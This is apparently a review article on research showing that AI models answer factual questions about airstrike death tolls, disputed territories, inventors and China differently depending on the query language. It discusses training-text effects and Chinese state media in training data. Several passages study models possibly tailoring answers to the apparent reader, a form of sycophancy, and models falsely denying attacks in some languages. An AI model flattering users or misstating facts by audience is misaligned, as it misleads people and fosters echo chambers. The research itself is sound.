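The question was about a Turkish attack on Kurds, but many of the answers in Turkish reported 13 dead Turkish soldiers in a cave. This refers to 13 Turkish captives whom Turkey says the PKK, the Kurdish armed group it was fighting, executed in February 2021.

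### The comparison with Arabic news

The simplest explanation for the gap is that the Arabic press exaggerated death tolls and GPT-3.5 repeated them. To test this, Steinert and Kazenwadel searched LexisNexis, a large news archive, for Arabic articles that mentioned an airstrike and the attack's location. The articles had to be published on the day of the attack or in the next three days. They matched each article to an attack using details such as the victims' identities, and discarded totals that covered several attacks.

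The death tolls in the Arabic press agreed with UCDP's. In both Hebrew and Arabic, GPT-3.5 gave significantly higher figures than the press did, so it was not simply repeating what each side had reported. Israeli reports that played down the deaths are unlikely to have led it to a figure above the Arabic press's count.

When GPT-3.5 gave a number in Hebrew, it was on average too high, which goes against the natural reading of the main result, that Hebrew answers understate deaths. The Hebrew numbers were still closer to the record than the Arabic ones, although GPT-3.5 also gave more false denials in Hebrew.

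The UCDP record is uncertain because it relies on international media, which may have taken their figures from the same local reports as the Arabic press. Its agreement with the Arabic press is therefore not independent confirmation. Journalists in war zones also miss deaths. The comparison covers only the airstrikes for which the researchers found Arabic reports, and the archive had no Hebrew or Kurdish news.

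The researchers found a death toll for only one of the 50 Turkish airstrikes in the Turkish news they searched. The article reported one death in Sinjar on 15 August 2018, while UCDP records five. This lack of reported death tolls is a plausible reason for the denials in Turkish. It is also a difference between what people write in the two languages, which the corpus explanation requires.

### How a recall failure can favour one side

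Steinert and Kazenwadel suggest that GPT-3.5 could not connect a particular attack to its death toll. A language model learns which words tend to appear together. Many texts contain "Israeli airstrike", "Gaza" and a number of deaths, but few are about one camp on one day in August 2014. If the model cannot retrieve the rare figure, it may give one that often appears near the same words, such as the toll of a famous attack or the running total for a whole war. Attacks often become famous because many people died in them, so these figures tend to be too high.

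Different attacks are famous in different languages. An attack that kills many Palestinians probably gets more coverage in Arabic than in Hebrew, so the death tolls that the model might reuse from famous attacks are larger when it answers in Arabic.

A rough formula shows how the two causes combine. Let t be the true death toll, p the chance that the model retrieves it, and b the average number it borrows when it fails. Then

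average answer = p × t + (1 − p) × b.

In the invented airstrike, the true toll t is 5. If the model recalls it with probability p = 1/2 and otherwise borrows a number that averages 19 in Arabic and 12 in Hebrew, its answers average 12 and 8.5, as before. When p is the same in both languages, the difference between the averages is (1 − p) times the difference between the average borrowed numbers. On this account, the gap disappears if the model always recalls the right toll, however much the two bodies of text differ, or if it borrows the same number on average in both languages.

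Here the recall failure produces errors with a political pattern rather than random ones. This can happen even if nobody lied about the airstrike in either language and the model didn't guess who was asking. Differences in script don't seem to be the cause. Kurmanji in Turkey uses the Latin alphabet, as Turkish does, yet the gap between Kurmanji and Turkish answers was about as large as the gap between Hebrew and Arabic answers.

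This mechanism is still partly conjecture. Apart from the deaths in the cave, the researchers did not trace the wrong numbers to other events. GPT-3.5 also learned from blogs and social media, which may have exaggerated the deaths in these airstrikes. In a comparison of five Israeli attacks, the model's Arabic accounts were more negative in tone than the Arabic news, which hints at the influence of such posts. If the posts also inflated the death tolls, part of the gap is an ordinary corpus effect.

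Asking about airstrikes on dates when there were none would help settle this. If GPT-3.5 gave equally inflated death tolls, and higher ones in Arabic, they could not have come from reports of a real strike on that date. Researchers could also count how often each attack appears in Hebrew and Arabic training text, to see which death tolls a model is most likely to reuse. *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage* (2026), which found a similar kind of invention, counted phrases such as "airstrikes in" followed by a country's name in Dolma 1.7, an open collection of training text.

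### Could the model be adapting to the reader?

The audience explanation also fits the main result. A question in Hebrew suggests an Israeli reader, and the model might give that reader a lower death toll or deny the attack. The explanation fits the Turkish answers about the cave as well, since they replace Kurdish victims with Turkish ones. It fits the comparison with the news less well, because a model that tailored its answers to Israeli readers would be unlikely to give them a higher toll than the Arabic press did. But the model could have started from an inflated number and lowered it for them.

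The design cannot rule this out, because the language and the apparent reader always changed together. GPT-3.5 was also told, in the query language, to act as a military historian, so in Hebrew it may have answered as an Israeli historian would.

Some evidence suggests that models' answers on this subject can vary with who is asking. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) measured how consistently models stated facts to people from different demographic groups. Scores ranged more widely on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict than on any other topic, from 0.49 for the worst model to 0.92 for the best. However, several of the worst model's answers were empty or invalid, so its score partly reflects technical failures.

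A better test would be to give the model a news report containing the correct death toll, so that it doesn't have to recall the number, and then ask the question in both languages. If the model still gave a lower number in Hebrew, the audience explanation would become much more plausible.

### Newer models and web search

Steinert and Kazenwadel repeated a simplified version of the test on GPT-4, with ten of the airstrikes from each conflict. The average death tolls were again higher in Arabic and Kurdish, and denials were again more common in Hebrew and Turkish. GPT-4 gave fewer denials than GPT-3.5, but also fewer exact numbers. The researchers call this tentative evidence, and both models are now outdated. Nobody seems to have published a similar test of casualty figures by language on models from 2025 or 2026, with or without web search, so the size of the gap in current models is unknown.

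Newer models still deny events in some languages but not in others. In September 2026, Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* asked Qwen3.7 Plus three times in each language, without web search, why the first round of Romania's 2024 presidential election was annulled. The model's Russian answers accepted that the annulment had happened, but its English and Romanian answers twice denied it. The model must have had the fact in English, because it answered correctly all three times when the English question was worded differently. A shortage of text is also unlikely to explain the denial in Romanian.

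For *Lost in Translation*, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, asked chatbots in March 2026 whether Americans were dying for Israel in the war with Iran. Gemini's English answers mentioned American casualties, while its Persian answers discussed the war as a future possibility. This is a closer parallel to the airstrike study, since Persian is the language of the side fighting the Americans. But several models' Persian answers were also out of date on other questions about the war, so the cause may be a lack of recent information in Persian.

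If recall failure is a large part of the problem, web search should help, because the chatbot can look up the death toll. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from the day's BBC news in six languages. The best answered more than 90 per cent correctly, and when a chatbot found the right source, it almost always got the answer right.

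Search failures caused over 70 per cent of the chatbots' errors. The chatbots were less accurate in Hindi (79 per cent) than in the other languages (89 to 91 per cent), partly because they used English sources that gave different details. The questions in each language came from different articles, so the study doesn't show whether the same question would get different answers in different languages.

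Search can also add differences between languages. Policy Genome found Russian state or state-linked media among the saved search results for 14 of 98 answers in Russian, and for none of the 98 matching answers in English. The saved results do not show whether the models used those pages.

Models also tend not to mention that their sources disagree. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), researchers hid two conflicting answers in a text of about 1,000 words, and the models almost always gave one without mentioning the other. The prompt asked for only a name, but the models still left most of the conflicts unmentioned when the researchers removed that instruction. A chatbot that finds one report of 20 deaths and another of 60 may therefore give a single figure. If a search in Hebrew ranks one report first and a search in Arabic ranks the other first,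 users asking in the two languages will get different numbers, even though the model learned nothing about the airstrike in training.

Chatbots with search can give widely varying figures even within one language, so a new test of them would need many answers per language. For *Stochastic lies* (2024), Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues asked three such chatbots in October 2023 how many Russian soldiers had died in the invasion of Ukraine up to that August. They asked each chatbot four times, and the answers ranged from 34,000 to 300,000.

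## Who owns a territory and who invented the radio

The airstrike study compared numbers. In many disputes between nations, the answer is a name instead, such as the country that owns an island or the person who invented the radio. Often no record settles these disputes, but researchers can still count how often a model gives each name in each language.

### Territories and their claimants

In 2023 Li and colleagues built BorderLines, a dataset with one multiple-choice question for each of 251 disputed territories from a Wikipedia list, such as whether Ceuta is a territory of Spain or of Morocco. They put each question to the models in English and in the main language of every country that claims the territory, using 49 languages in all. They used Google Translate to translate the sentence pattern once per language and then filled in the names, so the wording stayed the same for every territory.

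Their basic measure is the concurrence score, which is 100 if two answers name the same country and 0 if they don't. Ceuta is a city on the African coast that Spain governs and Morocco claims. In Li and colleagues' illustration, a model answers "Spain" in Spanish and English and "Morocco" in Arabic. The dataset records Spain as the controller, which gives these scores:

| Score | What it compares | Result for Ceuta |
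|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | The English answer with the record | 100 |
| Controller | The Spanish answer with the record | 100 |
| Non-controller | The Arabic answer with the record | 0 |
| Consistency | Each pair among the three answers | 33 |

Li and colleagues averaged each score over the territories and then calculated

language bias = (controller − non-controller) / non-controller.

A model whose answers don't depend on the query language has a bias of zero. GPT-4 named the country in control 76.9 per cent of the time on average when the question was in that country's own language, and 63.2 per cent when it was in another language. The gap of 13.7 points is a bias of 21.6 per cent relative to the lower figure. All the other models in the study were biased in the same direction, by 2 to 115 per cent.

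GPT-4 named an average of 1.29 countries per territory across languages, so it gave the same answer in every language for at least seven territories in ten. The prompt told it to pick one of the options and to avoid answering "unknown", so the scores show which side GPT-4 took when it had to choose.

### Answering as a citizen or a peacekeeper

Li and colleagues also tried persona prompts, which tell a model to answer as a described person. When GPT-4 had to begin its Russian answers with "As a citizen of Russia" and its Ukrainian answers with the Ukrainian equivalent, the bias rose to 33.8 per cent. It fell to 10.2 per cent when the model had to begin with "As a UN peacekeeper".

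The citizen persona widened the gap from 13.7 to 20.4 points, so the query language alone had produced about two thirds of the gap that language and a declared nationality produced together. This is consistent with GPT-4 already associating a question in Russian with a Russian point of view. But the persona describes the person answering rather than the person asking, so the result is only indirect evidence for the audience explanation. Later experiments describe the person asking.

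The peacekeeper prompt tested more than neutrality, because it also told GPT-4 to follow the internationally recognised status of the territory. That rule may have affected the answers more than the persona did. The prompt made GPT-4 answer "Ukraine" in both languages when asked about Crimea. But it introduced an inconsistency on the Golan Heights, which Israel controls and most countries regard as Syrian. GPT-4 had originally answered "Israel" in both Hebrew and Arabic, but as a peacekeeper it answered "Israel" in Hebrew and "Syria" in Arabic.

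### The comparison with sycophancy

Earlier research had found that models express liberal views to liberal users and conservative views to conservative ones. Li and colleagues regard their results as an example of the same behaviour, with the language of the question as the cue. They consider it undesirable because it too can help create echo chambers.

They offer this as a comparison and do not test it. The plain prompt did not state the user's opinion, and some answers are not what a flatterer would write. GPT-4 told Arabic speakers that the Golan Heights belong to Israel, and its Russian answer about Crimea included the note on Ukraine's claim.

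In most of the older open models in the study, the bias fell after post-training, whereas it should have grown if sycophancy were the cause. BLOOM, a base model with 7.1 billion parameters, had a bias of 94.2 per cent, while BLOOMZ, the same model after training to follow instructions, had 37.1 per cent. The bias also fell in two of the other three pairs of base and post-trained models.

This fits the corpus explanation better, although the comparison has two weaknesses. Sycophancy is more likely to come from training a model on users' approval than from training it to follow instructions. The researchers also treated the most probable country name in the query language as these models' answer. Spanish texts mention Spain often, so "España" could be the most probable name even if the model had learned nothing about Ceuta.

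Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, provide clearer evidence that models infer a country from the language of a question. They asked five models 70 questions such as "What is your country's international dialing code?" in Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English. A model has no country, so it has to say so or assume one. When asked in Japanese, the American model Llama 3 gave answers that human raters judged right for Japan 46 per cent of the time and right for the United States 21 per cent of the time. A Japanese model from Rakuten gave American answers to 64 per cent of the English questions and Japanese answers to 19 per cent.

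Kim and Kim treat this as bias on factual questions, but answering +81 in Japanese and +1 in English is not a contradiction if the model assumed a different country each time. The result shows that the model can use the query language as a cue, but it doesn't show that this cue decides the answer to a contested question. Kim and Kim also tested four real disputes, including the one over the islands that Korea calls Dokdo and Japan calls Takeshima. The answers reflected both the query language and the language that dominated the model's training. That part of the study has only 64 versions of its questions, too few to determine which influence is larger.

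In a follow-up to BorderLines, *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) gave models ten Wikipedia passages along with each question. When the search for passages covered several languages, the bias score fell from 28.7 to 5.9 for Command-R, an open model from the company Cohere, and from 23.6 to 0.9 for GPT-4o-mini. The question still came in the claimant's language, so a model that was mainly adapting to the apparent reader could have kept doing so. The drop is easier to explain if the models had been relying on one-sided memories, because the passages gave them other text to use.

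Providing passages only in the query language also lowered the bias score, but it reduced GPT-4o-mini's overall consistency score from 78.6 without passages to 71.7. Different text in each language can evidently make the answers differ. The models may also adapt their answers to the reader, since they sometimes interpreted the same passage in whichever way suited the answer they gave.

### Who invented the radio

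Italians usually credit Guglielmo Marconi with inventing the radio, and Russians credit Alexander Popov. In June 2026 Guey and colleagues asked eleven recent models about 21 inventions and discoveries, nearly all of them disputed between nations. Five of the models came from China, five from the United States and one from Europe. The researchers wrote the questions in twelve languages and asked every model each question five times. Some questions were open ("Who invented the radio?") and others offered two names.

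This produced 75,896 usable answers. Two language models recorded which inventors each answer named (a method called LLM-as-judge), and the analysis never used a model's record of its own answers. The two models agreed on 98.4 per cent of decisions about whether an answer named a given person. No human coders checked their records, but whether a name appears is much easier to judge than political tone.

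The researchers assigned each inventor the language of the nation most closely identified with the claim. They then compared how often the models named each inventor in that language and in the other eleven.

| Inventor and dispute | Associated language | Naming rate in that language (%) | Naming rate in the others (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popov, radio | Russian | 85 | 48 |
| Bi Sheng, printing | Chinese | 98 | 79 |
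| Santos-Dumont, aeroplane | Portuguese | 81 | 66 |
| Reis, telephone | German | 65 | 51 |
| Choe Yun-ui, printing | Korean | 71 | 59 |
| Paulescu, insulin | Romanian | 68 | 69 |
| Mendeleev, periodic table | Russian | 100 | 100 |
| Edison, light bulb | English | 84 | 84 |
| Newton, calculus | English | 100 | 100 |

Popov's 37-point gain is the largest by a wide margin. Results for the best-known English-language figures barely change, because the models name Newton, Bell and the Wright brothers in almost every answer in any language. The same is true of Mendeleev, so being famous everywhere matters more than being English. Edison and Tesla had room to gain from questions in English but gained almost nothing. Some lesser-known claimants also gained nothing from questions in their home country's language, including Nicolae Paulescu in Romanian and Carl Scheele, a claimant to the discovery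 of oxygen, in Swedish.

Only 4.6 per cent of answers presented a single inventor as settled fact. Another 34.9 per cent favoured one person while mentioning a rival or acknowledging the dispute, and 60.5 per cent treated the question as open. The models named Marconi almost every time in every language, so in Russian they usually added Popov without dropping Marconi. A model could do this without being sycophantic.

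### What an odds ratio of 1.80 means

Guey and colleagues combined all the inventors in one statistical model that also adjusted for answer length, question form and each inventor's prominence. They report that asking in the language associated with an inventor multiplies the odds of naming that inventor by 1.80 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.33 to 2.43).

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

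odds = p / (1 − p).

An odds ratio of 1.80 means that the odds of a model naming the inventor rise by 80 per cent, but the probability rises by less. If a model names someone half the time, the odds are 1, and multiplying them by 1.80 raises the probability to 64 per cent. If it already names someone 90 per cent of the time, the odds are 9, and the same multiplication raises the probability only to 94 per cent. The average gain was 6.3 percentage points. Popov's raw figures correspond to an odds ratio of about 6, so the radio is an unusually strong example.

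The average is probably too low for an ordinary user, though. Fewer than one in five prompts were open questions. The rest already contained two of the names, and models usually repeat a name that appears in the question. For the open questions alone, the odds ratio was 3.01, and 11.2 per cent of answers gave a single inventor as settled fact. Among the disputes, insulin had the highest share of such answers, at 23.6 per cent across both kinds of question. Most of them presumably credited Frederick Banting, whom the models almost always named, and left out Paulescu.

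### Why the inventor's own language helps

Guey and colleagues included magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) as a control. All three of its main claimants have English as their associated language, so asking in English should make no difference. It still raised the three naming rates by 2 to 4 points. Other gains of a few points, such as 6 points for the telephone pioneer Antonio Meucci in Italian, may therefore be partly background variation, but Popov's gain clearly isn't. The control provides little evidence about the cause, however, because its results would look much the same whether the main effect came from the training text or from a guess about the reader.

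Guey and colleagues also checked whether script could explain the effect. The judging models might have recognised "Попов" in Cyrillic more easily than a transliteration, or the models under test might have failed to connect the two spellings. When the analysis included only inventors whose associated language uses the Latin alphabet, the odds ratio was still 1.49. Four of the twelve query languages (Russian, Chinese, Korean and Hindi) use other scripts and normally transliterate foreign names, so Guey and colleagues are not quite right that these inventors' names are written identically in every language. The check makes it unlikely that spelling explains the whole effect, but it can't exclude some contribution. The odds ratio for the remaining inventors was higher, at 2.20, although that estimate is imprecise.

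The researchers then tested the simplest version of the corpus explanation, that Russian text contains more about Popov. They estimated the amount of text by the length of each inventor's Wikipedia article in every query language. Controlling for article length reduced the odds ratio only from 1.59 to 1.50, and length had no statistically significant effect of its own.

This weakens the idea that the amount of text determines the answer, but it weakens the corpus explanation only slightly. A short article that calls Popov the inventor of radio could influence a model more than a long one about Popov's life. Schoolbooks, news and forum posts also probably differ more between countries than Wikipedia does, because its editors often translate articles from one language to another.

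Guey and colleagues also counted signs that a country celebrates an inventor, such as holidays, stamps and statues. The language effect was larger for inventors with more of these signs. Popov had all eight that they looked for. Yet Choe Yun-ui had none and still gained 11 points in Korean, perhaps because Korea commemorates an early printed book and the city it came from. The Swiss clockmaker Jost Bürgi, a claimant to logarithms, also had none and gained 9 points in German. Celebration probably indicates which stories people tell in a language, and the model may learn those stories.

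The main limitation, which BorderLines shares, is that the language of the question and the language of the answer changed together. The models replied in the query language 99.2 per cent of the time. A question in Russian might lead a model to name Popov because it suggests a Russian reader. Or the language of the question may matter little, and "Popov" may just be a likely next word once the model has started a sentence in Russian about the invention of radio.

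Guey and colleagues suggest asking the question in several languages but requiring every answer in the same one. If a model named Popov just as often when it answered a Russian question in English as when it answered in Russian, writing in Russian could not be the cause. That result would still not distinguish the corpus explanation from the audience explanation.

### Reversed positions on political disputes

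Switching sides is a bigger change than naming an extra inventor. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* tested nine models on 24 political issues and reports that they reversed their position between languages in 36.7 per cent of cases. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, sided with Greece over the Aegean islands when asked in Greek and with Turkey when asked in Turkish.

That percentage covers only some of the study's 24 issues and nine models. Only seven issues had versions in two opposing languages, and two models could not answer the translated questions. Seven issues and seven models make 49 cases, and 18 reversals out of 49 is 36.7 per cent. The study's reported total of 525 translated answers also matches what seven models would have produced.

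Each position was the majority of three answers, one to each of three wordings, so chance could produce some of the reversals. If a model sides with India on Kashmir in 70 per cent of its answers, whatever the language, the majority of three answers will favour India 78 per cent of the time. The majorities in two languages will then disagree about a third of the time by chance alone. Most models were more consistent than that on most issues, but on Kashmir eight of the nine gave conflicting answers to different English wordings of the same question. Chance reversals should favour either side equally often, but according to the study, models tended to support the side whose language was in use. The study gives no count of how many of the 18 reversals fit that pattern.

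The study also has a translation problem. Its Russian version of the question about the war in Ukraine asks which side "came forward" in the conflict, while the English and Ukrainian versions ask which side is justified. The error did not reverse any answers, since all seven models supported Ukraine throughout. Six of the seven, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, also answered that Ukraine owns Crimea under every kind of prompt. GPT-4's split answer on Crimea in 2023 is therefore a poor guide to its successors, though the Aegean example shows that their answers can still split on other disputes.

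The study also calls language the most effective of the four ways it tested to change a model's position, ahead of presenting an opposing argument. For the seven models that answered in translation, switching languages changed 30 of 126 positions, or 24 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for an opposing argument. But when an issue had two translations, a change in either counted, so there were two chances to record a change.

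### A study that found little difference

Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave four models neutral summaries of 109 historical events, such as the Korean War, each with two national viewpoints drawn from the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union. The model had to choose one viewpoint, call both wrong or call both equally correct. When they repeated the test in Russian, Chinese and French, they found "only marginal differences" from English.

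Their own results are less uniform than that. Converting their percentages back into numbers of events gives these counts for the 65 events with a Soviet viewpoint and the 62 with a Chinese one.

| Model | Soviet view, asked in English | Soviet view, asked in Russian | Chinese view, asked in English | Chinese view, asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17 | 30 | 26 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12 | 15 | 18 | 18 |
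| Llama 4 Maverick | 6 | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| GigaChat-Max | 16 | 21 | 23 | 26 |

All four models chose the Soviet viewpoint more often when asked in Russian, and for GPT-4o-mini the increase was large. Asking in Chinese made little or no difference to support for the Chinese viewpoint. On the 14 events involving the United States and China, Qwen called both viewpoints equally correct for 6 in English and 13 in French. The samples are small and the four models judged the same events, so the table can't give a precise estimate, but "marginal" describes the Chinese results much better than the Russian ones.

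An explicit instruction had a far greater effect than any change of language. When the researchers told GPT-4o-mini in English to answer as a Chinese patriot, its support for the Chinese viewpoint on those 14 events rose from 3 to 13. Asking in Chinese without the instruction raised it only to 6.

So the two studies disagree partly about how to describe similar evidence. Their designs probably account for much of the rest. Salnikov and colleagues let a model call both sides equally correct, which gave it an alternative to switching sides. The stance study usually listed two countries after the question and asked which was justified. The two studies also covered different disputes. A modern Russian speaker may not share the Soviet view of the Greek Civil War, and much Russian writing since 1991 criticises Soviet policy, so the query language is a weaker sign of national opinion on Soviet-era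 topics than on the Aegean islands.

The most important difference may be that Salnikov and colleagues put both national viewpoints in the prompt, so the model did not have to recall either one. The other studies suggest that this matters, since language had less effect on the choice of inventor when the question supplied two names, and less effect on territorial answers when the model had passages to read. If models mainly chose answers to please the reader, supplying the viewpoints should have made that easier, because the reader's side was in the prompt. The small effects therefore suggest that the query language works largely by affecting what a model recalls. The Russian results are a reason for caution, since GPT-4o-mini moved towards the Soviet side even with both viewpoints in the prompt. A direct test would put the same disputes to the same models in each language, with and without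 the two viewpoints.

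## State media and answers about China

*State media control influences large language models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues (*Nature*, May 2026), reports six studies of news that the Chinese government has scripted or selected for distribution, which the researchers call state-coordinated media. The studies examine whether such news gets into training text and whether it makes models describe China's government more favourably. Waight, Yang and colleagues searched training text and ran an experiment that changed it, whereas the researchers who studied territories and inventors compared models' answers and could only guess what the training text contained.

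### An earlier comparison of China and the United States

Others had already suspected this kind of influence. In *Red AI?*, Zhou and Zhang (2023) put 533 political questions to GPT-3.5 in English and simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. They took the topics mainly from the human rights reports in which the Chinese and American governments criticise each other.

The English and Chinese answers agreed in content for 83 per cent of the questions about the United States but only 73 per cent of those about China. They agreed for 85 per cent of a set of science questions, so some disagreement occurred even without politics. In 58 of the 73 mismatched pairs about China, the Chinese answer portrayed the country more favourably. For example, GPT-3.5 answered in Chinese that rural children have the same right to education as urban children, but in English that the household registration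 system keeps rural children out of urban state schools.

Zhou and Zhang also scored the tone of each answer from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). Answers about American problems averaged about −0.33 in both languages. Answers about Chinese problems were less negative than that in Chinese (−0.16) and more negative in English (−0.56). Zhou and Zhang suspected that Chinese censorship had softened the Chinese answers and that Western talk of a "China threat" had made the English ones harsher, but they tested neither explanation.

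### Official wording in the training text

China suits such a test because researchers can trace some of the government's role in the news. The Communist Party's Publicity Department sends newspapers scripts to print, and an earlier project identified 530,694 articles that probably came from them. Waight and colleagues added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought and carries approved news.

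The first study searched for this material in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models, which has about 189 million documents in Chinese. A document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of the articles. Two research assistants read samples of the weakest matches and judged that 86 and 95 per cent of them involved copying.

About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the total, matched. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent depending on the keyword. Among documents about football or the weather, it was close to the overall rate.

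The researchers could trace only 12 per cent of the matching documents to a known government or news website, and the sites with the most matches include those of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer. Official wording evidently spreads well beyond the sites that first publish it, so a developer who blocked every government site would still train on most of it.

The researchers also report that matches are 41 times as common as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. However, they identified matches by copied passages and Wikipedia pages by web address. When they searched for passages copied from Wikipedia in the same way, the ratio fell to about 12.

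A matching page usually shares only some passages with an official article, so official wording probably makes up less of the text than 1.64 per cent suggests. But the search covers only two channels of state influence and cannot detect what censors removed. It establishes that a real training collection contains the kind of one-sided text that the corpus explanation requires, but not that OpenAI or Anthropic trained on that text or that it changes any answers.

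### Phrases that models complete from memory

OpenAI and Anthropic keep their training text secret, so the second study tested what their models could recite. Waight and colleagues selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media and about as many that were typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words and compared its continuation with the real one. To measure the difference, they used

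distance = (number of single-character changes needed) / (length of the longer text),

and counted a phrase as memorised if the distance was below 0.4.

The five models, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the state-coordinated phrases. These rates were at least as high as those for the other phrases, many of which were stock notices such as copyright disclaimers. For example, one model perfectly completed an official slogan about enhancing the "Four Consciousnesses" and strengthening the "Four Confidences".

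A model could learn a slogan like that from almost any official page, so completing it doesn't prove that the model was trained on the scripted articles. The researchers therefore also tested three-sentence passages from articles that many newspapers had printed, and the models could reproduce some of those too. That is hard to explain unless the articles, or copies of them, were in the training text.

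But a model that has memorised a party slogan does not necessarily repeat the party's view in its answers. It may also have been trained on a great deal of criticism of the party, and the second study does not show which affects its answers more.

### Training a model on scripted news

In their third study, Waight and colleagues took a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that had seen very little Chinese and continued its pretraining on Chinese documents. One copy received scripted news, a second received unscripted articles on similar topics from the same body of newspapers, and a third received ordinary web pages from CulturaX without any official matches. Each copy was trained on up to 64,000 documents. The researchers then gave all three copies and the original model the same short training in following instructions, nearly all of it in English.

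Each model answered 144 Chinese-language questions about China. GPT-4o compared each retrained model's answer with the original model's and picked the more favourable one, so a result of 50 per cent would mean no difference. It picked the retrained model's answer almost 80 per cent of the time when that model had been retrained on only 6,400 scripted articles. An answer could count as more favourable by criticising the government slightly less, so this result doesn't mean that almost 80 per cent of the answers praised the government.

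The answers to "Is China an autocracy?" show how far apart the models could be after 64,000 documents. These are translations from Chinese.

| Additional training text | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|
| None | "China is an autocratic country" |
| Ordinary web pages | "China is an autocratic state with a unitary political system" |
| Unscripted news | "China is not an autocratic country", but has a "hybrid" system |
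| Scripted news | "China is a democratic country" whose system reflects "people's democracy" |

The differences between the models were less clear on other questions. Asked whether China's local elections are fair and just, the original model said they are to a certain extent. All three retrained models said yes, although the one trained on unscripted news added that there were problems. The one trained on ordinary web pages even described the electoral system as multi-party.

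All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable on average, so part of the 80 per cent comes from training on more Chinese text of any kind. Scripted news had the largest effect. Because the unscripted articles covered similar topics in the same years, the difference between the copies trained on scripted and unscripted news is the best evidence that the government's scripts have an effect of their own.

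The experiment can't fully separate the state's influence from the views of Chinese writers in general, because the state also controls the newspapers that printed the unscripted articles, and much of the web text had been censored. A clean comparison would need text from a mainland China where the state didn't control the media, and no such text exists.

### Spread through shared tokens

The experiment helps separate the corpus explanation from the audience explanation. The researchers varied the documents used for retraining, but they asked the original model and the retrained ones the same questions in Chinese, with the same hints about who was asking. The instruction training was also the same for every model, so any difference in their answers must come from the documents.

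Still, the documents might have worked by changing the model's assumptions about its readers. A model trained on thousands of pro-government articles in Chinese could learn to treat people who write in Chinese as likely government supporters, and answer accordingly. Results in other languages can help show whether this is plausible.

Waight and colleagues asked the model trained on scripted news the same questions in seven more languages. The effect was largest in traditional Chinese, followed by Japanese and then Korean. Of these three, traditional Chinese shares the most tokens with simplified Chinese and Korean the fewest. The English answers also changed, but less than the Chinese ones.

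People in Taiwan and Hong Kong write in traditional characters, so a question in them doesn't suggest that the reader supports Beijing, and a question in Japanese suggests it even less. If the model had been fitting its answers to its readers' likely opinions, these languages should have been among the least likely to show a shift in favour of the Chinese government. The corpus explanation accounts for the pattern more easily. Training changed what the model does after certain characters, and traditional Chinese and Japanese contain many of those characters.

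Traditional and simplified Chinese also share grammar and vocabulary, so that result alone would not show that tokens matter. Japanese is more informative because it is unrelated to Chinese but uses characters borrowed from it. The effect was smaller in Vietnamese, which has many Chinese loanwords that are now written in Latin letters. Bandarkar and colleagues likewise found that models transfer facts better within a script than within a language family.

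One version of the audience explanation is still possible. The model might have linked the characters themselves to a pro-government reader without learning which communities use them, and such a crude association would spread in the same way. This could happen in a small model trained on little Chinese. It is a less plausible explanation for a large commercial model, which has been trained on enough text to learn that Taiwanese and mainland writers disagree about Beijing.

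If commercial models tailor their answers to their readers, they should support Taiwan's position more strongly in traditional Chinese than in English. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) put ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty to 17 models in both languages. Only GPT-4o Mini got full marks in both, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were among those that did not. Comparing each model's two scores could test this prediction, but the number of models with full marks can't, because it doesn't show in which language the others lost marks.

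### How far a small model can stand in for a large one

State-coordinated media makes up a small share of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, but in the experiment, the researchers gave one copy of Llama 2 additional pretraining on nothing else. Those articles were therefore the last text it was trained on. Recent training influences a model more strongly because it partly overwrites earlier training. The researchers advise caution for this reason in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article for the political science website Good Authority.

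To save computing power, the researchers also trained a small set of added weights and left the rest of the model unchanged. Nobody knows how closely this resembles the way a large company trains a model on trillions of words.

The results were similar when the researchers reduced the number of added weights, and when they used Llama 3.1, a newer model with 8 billion parameters. But the scripted news had less effect when they translated the instruction training into Chinese. Commercial models go through far more post-training, some of it in Chinese, which could weaken the influence of state media a good deal, or strengthen it if the people who rate the answers prefer the official view.

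The experiment shows that scripted news can shift a model's answers and that the shift can spread between languages. But the 80 per cent figure is of almost no use for estimating the size of the effect in ChatGPT or Claude.

### Answers from commercial models

In the fourth study, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, one of those models, questions about political leaders, institutions and systems, putting each question in both Chinese and English. They translated the answers into a single language. Nine research assistants, who did not know which answer came from the Chinese question, then chose the more favourable answer in each pair. The researchers had registered this design in advance.

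The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3 per cent of the time when the topic was China, but only 52.8 per cent of the time when it was another country, which is no better than chance. GPT-3.5 therefore isn't simply more positive in Chinese, and translation doesn't make all its Chinese answers seem more positive.

The average of 52.8 per cent covers some questions about other countries where most of the assistants preferred the answer to the Chinese question, and others where most preferred the answer to the English one. A second version of the study, with LLM judges and 828 questions about six countries, helps to explain the difference. Several models described Russia and North Korea more favourably in Chinese, but showed no clear pattern for Britain and the United States.

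In that version, the judges picked the Chinese answer about China 68.8 per cent of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2 per cent for the larger Claude 3 Opus. They picked it 72.6 per cent of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o. GPT-4o judged OpenAI's models and Opus judged Anthropic's. The researchers checked a sample of the results against human ratings, and correcting for the judges' errors changed little.

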